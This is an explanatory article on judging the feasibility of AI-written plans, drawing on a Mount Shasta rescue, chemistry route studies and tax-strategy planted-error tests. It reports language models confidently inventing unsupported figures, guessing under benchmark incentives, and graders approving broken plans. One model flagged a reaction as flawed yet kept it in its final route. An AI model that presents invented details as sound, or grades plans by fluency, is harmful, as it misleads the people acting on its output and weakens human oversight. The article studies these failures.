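# Checking AI-generated action plans for feasibility

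## What a feasible plan is, and why a fluent one can fail

An action plan is an ordered set of steps for reaching a stated goal, together with the materials, quantities, times and rules those steps depend on. A plan is feasible if carrying it out as written, under the actual constraints, would reach its goal. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now write plans for chemical syntheses, laboratory experiments, tax filings, weekend trips and military operations. Before language models, people judged a plan's feasibility partly by its writing, because someone who could describe a procedure in fluent technical detail had usually done something like it. Fluency is now much weaker evidence of feasibility, because a language model writes in the same assured manner whether or not the details are right.

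Work on AI safety depends on judging feasibility well, because people oversee AI systems partly by reading the actions they propose and allowing or refusing them. Many tests of AI capability also score written plans that nobody carries out, so any error the scorer misses distorts the capability estimate.

### A climb on Mount Shasta

At about 3 a.m. on August 30, 2026, three novice climbers left their base camp for the summit of Mount Shasta, a 14,179-foot volcano in northern California. They had planned the trip with Google's Gemini, some YouTube videos and a smartphone app, and they carried food and water for an eight-hour climb. FOX Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways* follows the US Forest Service's account. At 1 p.m., at 11,000 feet, the climbers debated turning back, but they continued and reached the summit at 7 p.m. Their navigation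 phone died on the way down, they called 911, one of them injured a knee, and around midnight they stopped in a remote canyon without warm layers or shelter. Rangers reached them at 9:30 the next morning. Strong winds prevented a helicopter rescue, so everyone walked, reaching the trailhead at about 6:30 p.m., nearly forty hours after the climbers had left camp.

Gemini's part in this is less clear than the headlines suggest. In a statement reported in ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026), the sheriff's office blamed Gemini for advising "far less food and water than their group required", but mentioned the eight hours only as the climbers' planned ascent. Engadget's *PSA* attributes the eight-hour figure to Gemini. Neither outlet prints the conversation, so the figure may have been Gemini's estimate or the climbers' assumption.

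Either way, the case separates four qualities of a plan that are easy to run together:

- A plan is *readable* if the people who are to use it can follow it.
- It is *complete* if it has an entry for everything the goal requires.
- It is *plausible* if nothing in it looks wrong to the person reading.
- It is *feasible* if it would work.

The climbers had no trouble following the advice. It covered the route and what to pack, and it explained why simple carbohydrates were better than fats (fats "take too long to digest"), a detail that made it sound like a climber's advice. It also had gaps that three novices were unlikely to notice. How plausible a plan seems depends on who reads it, and a ranger would probably have questioned the eight hours.

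Whether a plan is feasible depends on the climbers as well as the mountain. Eight hours from that camp may be a fair estimate for fit climbers who know the route, but these three needed twice as long. Nick Meyers, the Forest Service's lead climbing ranger there, made a similar point in Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026), saying "It wasn't terrible information" and that the climbers had also made bad decisions. A reader who checks the estimate against a guidebook without asking who is climbing will not see that it is wrong for this party.

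An *unsound detail* is a specific in a plan (a quantity, a tool, a rule, a duration, a step) that reads as competent but is wrong or impossible. Meyers described two more from the same year: a visitor carrying a very bad AI-drawn map, and a woman camping in a prohibited area because ChatGPT had told her she could. A *fatal error* is a single unsound detail that makes the whole plan fail. The eight-hour figure comes close to one, because the amounts of food and water depended on it and are right only if the climb takes eight hours.

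The party spent the night in a canyon partly because of the eight-hour figure and partly because they did not turn back when they fell behind it. Rangers advise climbers to turn around at noon if they have not reached the top. The plan fit that rule, since a 3 a.m. start would have put the party on the summit at 11 a.m. But by 1 p.m. they had gained only about 2,600 of the roughly 5,800 feet between camp and summit. Turning back then would have meant giving up the summit and little else.

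### Who rates a plan, and with what

A *rater* is a person or program that scores a plan without carrying it out. The climbers were in effect raters of the least informed kind, laypeople. A *domain expert* works in the plan's field and could carry out the plan or supervise it. Experts are expensive and read slowly, so developers of AI systems increasingly use a *language-model grader*, a language model given the plan and instructions for scoring it. It can score thousands of plans in a day, but it can also have *agreement bias*, a tendency to judge that any plan it receives works. Some raters can compare the plan with a *reference answer*, a known good solution, though a new problem may not have one.

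Most raters score against a *rubric*, which is a written list of criteria or a scale with a description for each level. Using a rubric means different raters look at the same things, and its design affects what they can catch.

For anyone about to act on the plans, the most useful single number about a rater is the *false approval rate*, the share of wrong plans that the rater approves. It can be high even when the rater's overall accuracy is high. Suppose 20 of 100 plans would not work, and a rater approves all 80 good plans and 5 of the bad ones. That rater is right 95 times in 100, but the false approval rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%.

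Other checks go beyond reading the plan. *Grounding* means checking a plan's details against an outside source, such as a database, a tool or the text of a law. The climbers could have done this by phoning the ranger station, which the sheriff's office now recommends. A *validator* is a program that applies a plan's steps in order to a formal model of the world and reports the first step that cannot be taken. It works only where someone has written such a model, and most real-life situations don't have one. *Staged validation* orders checks by the resources they require, starting with reading, then simulation, a small trial and finally full execution. A plan must pass each stage before moving to the next.

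### Averages and chains

Suppose a rubric scores mountain plans by averaging ten criteria, each worth one point. Nine check for details such as a route, a start time, a turnaround time and an amount of water, and one checks that the climbing time is realistic for this party. A plan that gets everything right except the climbing time scores 0.9. Another plan has a realistic climbing time but omits the headlamps, the sunscreen and the parking permit, so it scores 0.7. The first plan scores well above the second, even though following it leads to a rescue and following the second leads only to sunburn and a fine.

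Giving the climbing time more weight helps less than one might expect. If it counts three points and the other criteria one each, the bad plan still scores 9 out of 12, or 0.75. Its weight has to exceed 9, the combined weight of the other criteria, before the score drops below one half. It is hard to build a veto into an average, but some tests now have one. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a page where the testing firm Artificial Analysis also describes its other benchmarks, covers a test of legal work in which a document that satisfies every criterion gets no credit if it contains a material invention.

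Longer plans are also more likely to contain an error. If each of a plan's *n* steps is right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, then all the steps are right with probability *p* to the power *n*. With 20 steps that are each right 98% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is only about 67%.

| Chance that each step is right | All of 10 steps right | All of 20 steps right | All of 50 steps right |
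|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 98% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

Suppose each step in such a twenty-step plan has a 98% chance of being correct. A rater who marks a hundred of these plans step by step will report that about 98% of the steps are correct, but about 33 of the plans will contain at least one wrong step. Whether those plans fail depends on which steps are wrong, and some steps matter very little.

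The independence assumption is usually false to some degree. A single misunderstanding tends to spoil several steps of the same plan, as the eight hours spoiled the food and the water. Errors therefore cluster in fewer plans, and more plans have none. In the extreme case, where all twenty steps are either right or wrong together, the chance that they all hold is 98%, not 67%. People also fix a plan as they carry it out, if they notice the problems in time. The table is therefore best read as a pessimistic guide, but it shows why even an imperfect check can help. A reader who finds and corrects four out of five wrong steps cuts the error rate per step from 2% to 0.4%, which raises the chance that all twenty hold from 67% to about 92%.

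### Why models write down figures they do not know

A language model is first pretrained to continue text from a very large collection of documents. Where a human expert's plan would give a temperature or a duration, the most likely continuation is a temperature or a duration, so the model will produce one even if nothing in those documents determines the correct value.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put this on a mathematical footing. ("Hallucination" is the field's word for a plausible falsehood from a model.) They asked an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation starts from a simpler task, which is sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Half the statements to sort come from the training text, which they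 assume to be true, and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, and err_sort is the rate at which it missorts. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and they argue that it is small after pretraining. If the training text has no pattern that distinguishes true statements from false ones, err_sort approaches one half, as if by guessing, and nearly everything the model generates on the subject is wrong.

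One consequence is that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Many details in an action plan also appear in the training text only once, or never. For example, the time three particular novices will take on a particular route isn't in any document.

The bound does not rule out a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, which makes no errors but is useless as a language model. Something else must therefore explain why so many errors remain after later training, which developers often design to reduce them. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0, so a model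 scores best by always guessing, and developers who tune their models to climb the rankings will end up with models that do. If a wrong answer loses a point, the expected score from guessing is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, which is positive only when the model is more likely right than wrong. Training on human approval also contributes to the errors.

This second half of the account is an argument from incentives, and it doesn't establish how strong the incentive is in practice. The best available evidence is how much models differ. The AA-Omniscience benchmark asks factual questions across fields such as law, health and software engineering, and subtracts credit for wrong answers. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence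 Index* (2026) puts the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November 2026. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis lists is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

Guessing rates among leading models range from 4% to 59%, which suggests that guessing is not a fixed property of the technology. The range is consistent with guessing depending on what developers choose to reward. Rates also change quickly. On an earlier version of the question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Scoring has begun to change modestly too. The firm's main index now gives 5% of its weight to not guessing and 10% to answering the same benchmark's questions correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

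The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model fails to get right, so a model that gives few wrong answers overall can still have a high rate. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones, per hundred questions) of 67. That implies about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions and a hallucination rate of about 57%. The model seldom lacks the answer, but when it does, it usually guesses. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%, which suggests caution but doesn't measure how much the model knows.

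Both numbers matter to someone using a plan. A plan might call for two details the model cannot get right. If the benchmark's rates for short questions also applied to plans (they may not), a model with a 59% rate would invent at least one of those details 83% of the time, and a model with a 4% rate about 8% of the time. The more cautious model would leave a visible gap that somebody could fill.

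### What unsound detail looks like

*Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025) looks closely at such details in systems engineering, the discipline that turns a vague need into specifications for a complicated machine. It uses documents about Bulldog, a fictional unmanned ground vehicle that finds and neutralizes threats such as landmines. Faculty at the US Defense Acquisition University had invented Bulldog for teaching. The researchers divided the documents into 52 passages and had three models of the time (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude) write each passage from a prompt. The passages are specifications, not action plans, but they consist of the quantities and limits a plan would depend on.

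They first used a program called MAUVE to measure how closely the results resembled the experts' text, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the first two styles of prompt, every model scored almost zero. With the third, GPT-4 reached 0.91, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.97 and Claude 0.99. The main change was in length, because the new prompts told the model how long the answer should be, for example no more than four sentences. This moved the score from the bottom of the scale almost to the top, even though a length limit adds nothing to what a model knows about vehicles.

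Two coders then independently compared Claude's set, which had scored highest, with the experts' text, and a third researcher combined their findings. They found three recurring faults. The first was fixing requirements too early, at a stage when the document is supposed to state needs and leave the solutions open. Asked for an environmental attribute, the experts had written that the vehicle must comply with US environmental regulations and with treaties the country has signed. Claude wrote that it "shall be operable" from −20 to +60 degrees Celsius and in sandstorms, with no standard or analysis to support the numbers. More than half of the 35 prompts of this kind produced premature requirements.

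Another problem was overspecification. For force protection, the experts had asked only for a probability above 0.95 of detecting a mine, which can be measured. Claude's version required the vehicle to protect soldiers, civilians, infrastructure and information against enemy attack, terrorism, accidents, natural disasters and disease. No test could establish that a vehicle meets this requirement, though it reads as more thorough than the experts' sentence and a rater with a checklist might well prefer it.

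The study has clear limits. It relies on a single set of expert documents, which the researchers treated as the truth although other good answers surely exist, and it does not report how often two of the three faults occurred overall. By the time the paper came out, newer models had replaced the ones tested, as Topcu and colleagues point out, and a current model may well avoid these particular mistakes. The result about measurement is less dated. A program that compares style gave a score of 0.99 to a set of documents containing absurd numbers.

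The remaining fault, estimates without any basis, produced the most absurd numbers. The experts had limited the cost of one vehicle to $0.6 million. Claude set the limit at $383 million in fiscal-year 2020 dollars, more than the price of an F-35 fighter. The prompt had required a specific threshold, and Claude supplied one without warning that it had no basis for an estimate. Another prompt asked for the total cost of owning the whole fleet. The experts' limit was $3.5 billion, and Claude's was $25 million, about a fifteenth of what it had given for a single vehicle. A reader needs some idea of what military vehicles cost to doubt the $383 million. Anyone who compares the two answers can see that they conflict, but each prompt had run separately, and each answer looked fine on its own.

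## Chemical synthesis plans: expert chemists and a language-model grader disagree

A program that compares style can't detect that $383 million is too much for a mine-clearing vehicle. A language-model grader at least processes the content, and one of the first tests of whether that helps came from chemistry. A synthesis plan, or route, lists the reactions that turn compounds one can buy into a target molecule. One reaction that doesn't work usually ruins the plan, because every later step needs that reaction's product.

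*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) introduced ChemCrow, a system that connects OpenAI's GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools. The team worked with chemists to draw up 14 tasks, which included planning syntheses, designing molecules and explaining reactions. Both ChemCrow and GPT-4 alone, instructed to act as an expert chemist, answered each task. Four expert chemists and a separate copy of GPT-4, called EvaluatorGPT, then rated both sets of answers.

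### What each rater had to judge

The chemists scored every answer on the correctness of its chemistry, the quality of its reasoning and how far it completed the task. They also said which of the two answers satisfied them more. To hide which system wrote each answer, the team shuffled the order and added a summarizing step that rewrote ChemCrow's output in the style of an ordinary chatbot. The team also drew each molecule as a diagram. This was hard for GPT-4's answers, because the name of a substance often did not match the reactions supposed to produce it.

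EvaluatorGPT had different instructions. It had to act as a teacher grading students and base the grade only on whether the answer addressed the task and whether the overall thought process was correct. It also had to list strengths and weaknesses and suggest improvements. As Bran and colleagues describe them, the instructions did not include a separate mark for chemical accuracy.

The chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow, especially on the harder tasks. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports that they scored ChemCrow 9.24 out of 10 for accuracy and GPT-4 alone 4.79. EvaluatorGPT gave GPT-4 alone the higher average grade, usually because its answers were fluent and seemed complete.

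Part of this disagreement may come from the difference in instructions. In the journal version of the paper, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) report that the chemists rated the two systems about equally on quality of reasoning, the criterion closest to what EvaluatorGPT had to grade. The chemists' preference rested mainly on accuracy and completeness. In the 2023 version, ChemCrow was ahead on all three criteria.

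### The catalyst route

Different instructions cannot explain the disagreement over Takemoto's catalyst, a compound that speeds up certain reactions and favors one of two mirror-image products. ChemCrow proposed joining two building blocks in a single step, and the chemists rated this highly. GPT-4 proposed six steps. Several of them added and later removed unnecessary protecting groups, which temporarily keep part of a molecule from reacting. Other steps led away from the target, and one risked disrupting the spatial arrangement of atoms that makes the catalyst selective.

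The route also ends at the wrong molecule. GPT-4's starting material has an alcohol group and a nitrogen with two methyl groups. Takemoto's catalyst has the same nitrogen group but no alcohol. GPT-4's route uses up the nitrogen group in the second step and uncovers the alcohol in the last, but GPT-4 still calls the product Takemoto's catalyst. A reader can see the mismatch by comparing the structures, without knowing how chemists normally make the compound.

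EvaluatorGPT gave this answer the higher grade. Its stated reasons were that the answer "addresses stereochemistry and protecting group strategies" (stereochemistry is the spatial arrangement of atoms) and shows "a deep understanding of organic synthesis". It therefore credited two of the features that the chemists had marked as faults. A checklist that included "discusses stereochemistry" and "uses protecting groups" would have led to the same mistake.

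The chemists preferred GPT-4 alone on some easy tasks with well-known targets, such as the insect repellent DEET and the painkiller paracetamol. The training text contains these syntheses, so GPT-4 could give a fuller answer from memory, whereas ChemCrow was instructed to prefer its tools to its own knowledge. Well-known syntheses appear often in the training text, unlike the birthdays mentioned only once that Kalai and colleagues used to explain invented facts. Success on paracetamol is therefore poor evidence that a model can be trusted with an obscure catalyst.

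### Three explanations for the grader's preference

Bran and colleagues argue that the grader failed because a model that lacks the understanding to answer a question also lacks the information to evaluate answers to it. This fits the catalyst example, where GPT-4 wrote a route to the wrong molecule and then approved it. But it is doubtful as a general rule, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A finished sudoku, for example, takes a minute to check and much longer to solve. The flaw in the catalyst route was similarly easy to check for.

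Another possible explanation is self-preference, since GPT-4 was both the grader and one of the systems being graded. But ChemCrow also ran on GPT-4, so a general bias toward GPT-4's prose would have helped both systems. The plain GPT-4 answers differed in that their chemistry came from the same stored knowledge the grader would use to check them. If GPT-4 has learned something false about a reaction, it will tend to write the error and later accept it. Self-preference is then hard to distinguish from faulty knowledge, and the practical remedy is a grader that tends to make different errors.

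EvaluatorGPT also had no reference answer, but this looks like a weaker explanation for its disagreement with the chemists. Its instructions told it to compare the strengths of each approach, so it probably saw ChemCrow's correct one-step route, though nobody told it that the route was correct. A reference can also mislead a grader, because a chemical target usually has several good routes and the recorded one may not be the best. *Enhancing Multi-Step Chemical Mechanism Prediction with Graph-Guided Preference Data* (2026) describes a reaction for which experts judged a model's account of the mechanism more reasonable than the reference, so a grader that trusted the reference would have marked the better answer wrong.

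Separating these explanations would require giving the same answers to a grader from another company and to GPT-4 with a reference answer. The ChemCrow study did neither, and EvaluatorGPT graded each of the 14 tasks only once. The study provides good evidence that EvaluatorGPT failed, but much weaker evidence about the cause.

### How the tools ground a route

ChemCrow's accuracy came largely from grounding. GPT-4 works in a loop in which it writes down what it needs next, names a tool and supplies the input. Text generation then pauses while the tool runs, and the result goes back to the model as an observation. For a synthesis, the loop runs roughly as follows:

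1. GPT-4 names a compound. A tool looks the name up in chemical databases, or parses it if the databases have no entry, and returns the structure as a SMILES string, a standard way of writing molecules as text.
2. A planner from IBM, built on a model trained specifically on reactions, takes the structure and proposes a route. It then converts the route into actions for a machine, with solvents and conditions.
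3. IBM's robotic platform, RoboRXN, checks the actions and returns errors, for example that there is not enough solvent or that a purification step is invalid.
4. A language model edits the procedure and resubmits it until no errors remain. The system then asks the user for permission to start.

The platform ran four syntheses this way, for DEET and three catalysts, and each produced the expected compound. One of the catalysts was Takemoto's catalyst, made by joining the two building blocks in one step, and its successful synthesis settled the disagreement between the chemists and the language-model grader in the chemists' favor.

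Credit for this result belongs to the whole system. Bran and colleagues say that a person with access to the same tools would probably have got the same result by using them one at a time. *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2026) makes the same point about route-planning agents in general.

### What the loop lets through

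RoboRXN's check establishes that the robot can carry out the actions, but not that the reaction will happen. A procedure with enough solvent but the wrong starting material can still pass. If the planner proposes a bad route, the loop will revise the procedure only until the robot can run it.

Even tools that work as designed can make inaccurate predictions. In another experiment, ChemCrow trained a small statistical model to choose a light-absorbing molecule with an absorption peak at 369 nanometers. Chemists made the molecule and measured its peak at 336. The team counted this as approximately right, and it may have been close enough for their purpose, but they could find the difference only by making the molecule and measuring it.

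The language model can also misread correct tool output. Bran and colleagues ran one task five times, asking for the products of the same reaction with two different catalysts. The tools returned the right products every time. In two of the runs, GPT-4 mistook one of the SMILES strings for a different type of molecule and based a wrong explanation on that mistake. *Atom-anchored LLMs speak Chemistry* (2025), in which laboratory chemists checked model-proposed steps for five published molecules, also traces most errors to misread structures.

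One defense against wrong tool output is to consult several tools. *ReTRACE* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer planning system that queries five reaction-prediction programs at once. In a later audit by a language-model grader, steps proposed by only one program failed 28.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for steps proposed by two programs and 0.2% for steps proposed by three or more. These are not laboratory failure rates, but the difference is large.

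Tools also raise false alarms. In *Rachel*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used two programs that predict a reaction's product from its ingredients. Both programs had the recorded product among their top ten predictions for only 71.7% of the steps in a benchmark's reference routes, which the field uses as known good answers. Requiring both programs to confirm each step would therefore reject more than a quarter of the steps in these routes.

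A warning is also of little use if the planner can ignore it. While training an open-weight model for ReTRACE, Xie and colleagues found that the model would, in its text, flag a reaction as flawed but still include it in the final route. RoboRXN's check works better in this respect because a procedure with errors does not run.

### Better judges in 2025 and 2026

Bran later led a project that relies on language models as judges. *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation*, by Bran, Neukomm and colleagues (2025), reverses the ChemCrow arrangement. Conventional search software proposes the routes, and a language model scores how well each one fits a chemist's request, such as forming a particular ring early. The models had some success even though they struggle to write valid structures themselves. This is evidence against the strict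 claim that a model cannot grade what it cannot solve.

Language models can still be unreliable judges of synthesis routes. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, did no better than random choice even on short routes. On the hardest targets, with routes of up to 50 reactions, every model struggled except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose scores were still far from ideal. Models often assessed reactions in groups and so missed details in individual steps. Knowing chemistry also isn't enough to match chemists' judgment. According to *A Benchmark Resource for Chemistry-Focused LLM Evaluation*, a summary of the ChemBench test, models that excelled at its other questions often did no better than chance at predicting which of two molecules chemists would prefer.

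The later version of this work, Synthegy, appeared in the journal *Matter* in April 2026 with a double-blind test. *AI helps chemists design molecules step by step*, an article from EPFL, the team's Swiss university, reports that 36 chemists gave 368 valid evaluations and agreed with the system 71.2% of the time on average. This is encouraging compared with the EvaluatorGPT result, but it measures something different. Synthegy's main task is to judge whether a route follows a request, and a route can do that and still fail in the lab. An agreement rate also gives little information about false approvals. If chemists approved 71% of a set of routes, a rater that approved everything would agree with them 71% of the time while approving every route they rejected. EPFL's article also doesn't report how often two chemists agree with each other, which would be a useful comparison.

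ReTRACE is closer to a rerun of the ChemCrow comparison, because Xie and colleagues tested the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without their chemistry tools. Software first rejects any route that it cannot parse or that does not produce the target. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then grades the remaining routes one step at a time, and a single failed step fails the route. A failed route gets one appeal, in which a fresh run of Opus 5 makes the strongest case it can that the failed steps could work. The table gives the share of targets for which a system's top-ranked route passed.

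| Targets | GPT-5.6 Sol writing routes directly | GPT-5.6 Sol in ReTRACE | Claude Opus 4.8 in ReTRACE | GPT-6.2 Astra in ReTRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 difficult molecules | 32.1% | 65.8% | 70.0% | 97.9% |
| 141 molecules from 2025 medicinal chemistry papers | 40.4% | 75.9% | 82.3% | 99.3% |
| 30 recently approved drugs | 30.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% | 96.7% |

This time the language-model grader favored the setup with tools, as the chemists had in 2023. The two GPT-5.6 Sol setups also had different time limits and search budgets, so the tools may not account for the whole difference. The table also shows that the grader, a Claude model, passed far more routes from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra than from Claude Opus 4.8. This is not a controlled test of self-preference, since Astra is newer and may plan better, but any self-preference was too small to put Opus 4.8 ahead of Astra.

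*Rachel* offers a cleaner comparison. Li and colleagues had two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, grade unlabeled routes from four methods in random order. The routes consisted only of SMILES strings, so the graders could not reward fluent prose. Both graders gave the highest average score to the system in which GPT-5.5 worked with software checks, although Opus 5 scored GPT-5.5's direct routes almost as high. Removing the prose and using a second company's model are easy precautions, and either might have changed EvaluatorGPT's verdict on the catalyst.

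A researcher with a background in synthetic chemistry reviewed 59 of the routes and agreed with the ReTRACE audit on 57. In one of the two disagreements, the audit passed a route that the chemist failed. Xie and colleagues also report a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.93, which implies that the chemist rejected between 21 and 38 of the routes. The audit therefore passed between about 3% and 5% of the routes the chemist rejected, which would be an excellent false approval rate.

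The true rate is probably higher, because the reviewer could see the audit's verdict and reasons before deciding, which makes agreement more likely. The routes also covered only six targets. The appeal can restore good routes that failed the first reading, but it doesn't recheck routes that passed, including bad ones. Xie and colleagues call for blind reviews by several chemists and for judges from other model families.

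They also took ReTRACE's routes for two further molecules into the laboratory, after chemists had reviewed and changed both. One route placed a difficult coupling so late that the crowded molecule would have given a poor yield, so the chemists moved it to the start. The route also left a group exposed that could have interfered with a key reaction, so they protected it. GPT-4's catalyst route had the opposite problem, because it included protecting groups it did not need. Both revised syntheses succeeded, but nobody ran the original routes, so the experiments cannot show whether those would have worked as written.

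## Tax strategies: plans with one planted step that makes them fail

In the chemistry studies, checking whether a grader had wrongly approved a route required a chemist's review or a laboratory synthesis. A planted-error test avoids that work because the tester already knows that every changed plan fails. The tester takes a working plan, changes one step so that the plan cannot work, and asks a rater to judge it. The share of changed plans that the rater approves is its false approval rate.

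Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) built such a test from US tax law in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* A tax-minimization strategy is a series of transactions meant to lower someone's tax bill under the wording of particular laws, and one misplaced step can lose the whole benefit. *Shelter Check* (Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek, 2022) had already proposed the larger project of using AI to find such strategies so that Congress or the Treasury could close the loopholes first. That system would produce far more candidates than a tax agency could investigate, so it would need a rater to pick out the ones that work.

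### One changed step

The dataset, also called Shelter Check, contains 36 known strategies. Most come from a public list of abusive transactions kept by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and the rest come from court cases, an IRS news release and drafting flaws in the 2017 tax act. These sources leave out the details on purpose, so tax experts had to reconstruct the steps, which took at least nine hours per strategy. Each entry contains the relevant legal texts, the starting facts, the goals, the steps (about four on average), a legal analysis and a planted step that replaces one of the real ones.

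In the first strategy, a foreign person owns an asset with a built-in loss of $80, and the goal is for an American taxpayer to claim that loss. One step gives a legal power to the American. The planted version gives it to the foreign owner instead, so the American's taxes no longer fall. The new sentence looks as professional as the old one, so a reader has to apply the law to see what the change does.

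The researchers asked whether each strategy was potentially *viable* and whether it was *correct*. Viability corresponds to the "reasonable basis" that can protect a taxpayer from penalties if they disclose the strategy. A correct strategy would hold up in court. Many real strategies are viable but not correct, and their users hope that nobody audits them.

Four models answered both questions for the 36 real strategies and the 36 broken ones, without seeing the legal analysis. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and the fourth was Llama 3.3, a non-reasoning model used as the baseline.

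| Model | Real strategies judged viable | Broken strategies judged viable | Real strategies judged correct | Broken strategies judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 35 | 12 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 34 | 14 | 31 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 35 | 20 | 22 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 36 | 31 | 26 | 11 |

According to Blair-Stanek and colleagues, a domain expert would have called none of the broken strategies viable. o3 therefore wrongly approved 33% of them, Gemini 39%, Claude 56% and Llama 86%. Llama approved nearly everything, so its approval of a real strategy carries almost no information. These rates are rough because there were only 36 strategies. Claude's true rate could plausibly be from 40% to 70%, and o3's from 20% to 50%, so the order of the reasoning models is uncertain.

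The real strategies that the models did not judge correct are harder to interpret, because a well-known strategy can still lose in court. o3 rejected ten on this question, and some of those rejections may not be mistakes.

### The zeros in the last column

The zeros in the last column are very weak evidence of how often the three reasoning models would call a failing strategy correct, so they don't show that asking the stricter question is an easy remedy. In the first drafts, these models kept inventing facts that would let a strategy succeed. The researchers rewrote the planted steps to rule out those assumptions one by one, and stopped when all three models judged none of the broken strategies correct. The paper does not report the counts for the first drafts, which would have been more informative. Llama's count of 11 is better evidence, because the researchers did not use Llama's answers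 to decide when to stop rewriting.

The rewriting probably affected the viable column too, although the researchers did not monitor that column while rewriting. A planted step that rules out every convenient assumption is easier to reject on either question, so the figures of 12, 14 and 20 are probably lower than they would have been with the first drafts. Some of those drafts may have been ambiguous, in which case approving them was not always an error. Still, a grader in use would face ambiguous plans, because nobody rewrites a client's plan until a model can detect its flaw.

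Litvak (2026) had the opposite problem in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The first errors Litvak planted in ten psychology papers were so easy that the models found them immediately. Litvak then made the errors harder, partly by deleting text instead of altering it. On the final set of 100 errors, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. One tester made the errors harder and the other made them easier, and both results depend on where the tester stopped. Difficulty also varies with which model plants the errors. In *FLAWS* (2025), another test on scientific papers, errors inserted by GPT-5 were generally harder to identify than errors inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

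Some planted errors may also not be real errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a hand check in which only 33 of 40 machine-planted errors were judged valid. A better procedure would be to have an independent expert confirm that each planted step makes its plan fail, then freeze the wording and test models that played no part in the drafting.

Planted-error tests are most useful for comparing raters on the same set and for showing what kind of error they miss. When Litvak pooled the findings of every system, seven errors were still missed, all of them deletions. Shelter Check replaces steps but never removes them, so it cannot show whether a grader would notice a missing step. Its advantage over Litvak's test, which did not count false alarms, is that raters also judge the real strategies. This would reveal a rater that did well on planted errors only by objecting to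 everything.

### Seventy-two strategies written from scratch

The researchers also had two 2024 models, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each write one complete strategy per entry, using the legal texts, facts and goals from all 36 entries. A tax expert graded the 72 strategies from 0 to 3. A 3 meant that the strategy worked under the laws supplied, met the goals and was commercially realistic, even if it was nothing like the known one. A 2 generally meant that the strategy needed a small change to work, a 1 meant that it needed substantial changes, and a 0 meant that even substantial changes would not make it work.

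o1-preview got full marks for 11 of its 36 strategies and Claude 3.5 for 7. Most of o1-preview's strategies got either a 0 or a 3, so its average of 1.47 describes hardly any of them.

The four models from the planted-step test then graded some of these strategies on the same scale. Blair-Stanek and colleagues compared their grades with the expert's using rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the items in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. It was 0.48 for o3, 0.48 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude gave no zeros and graded half the strategies higher than the expert did. Rank correlation does not measure whether a grader's scores are too high overall, because adding a point to every grade would leave the order unchanged.

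An easier grading task gave a much higher figure. When a model had to fill in one blank step of a known strategy, o1's grades had a rank correlation of 0.89 with an expert's. The researchers suggest that a whole strategy is harder to grade than a single step. But o1 could also see the original step and only had to judge how closely the new one matched it, which probably matters at least as much. It did not have to work out whether the new step would succeed, and it would have given a low grade to a different step that also worked.

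Agreement bias matters most when good plans are scarce, as they were here. Let *t* be the share of plans that work, *a* the share of working plans that a grader approves, and *f* its false approval rate. Then

share approved = *t* · *a* + (1 − *t*) · *f*

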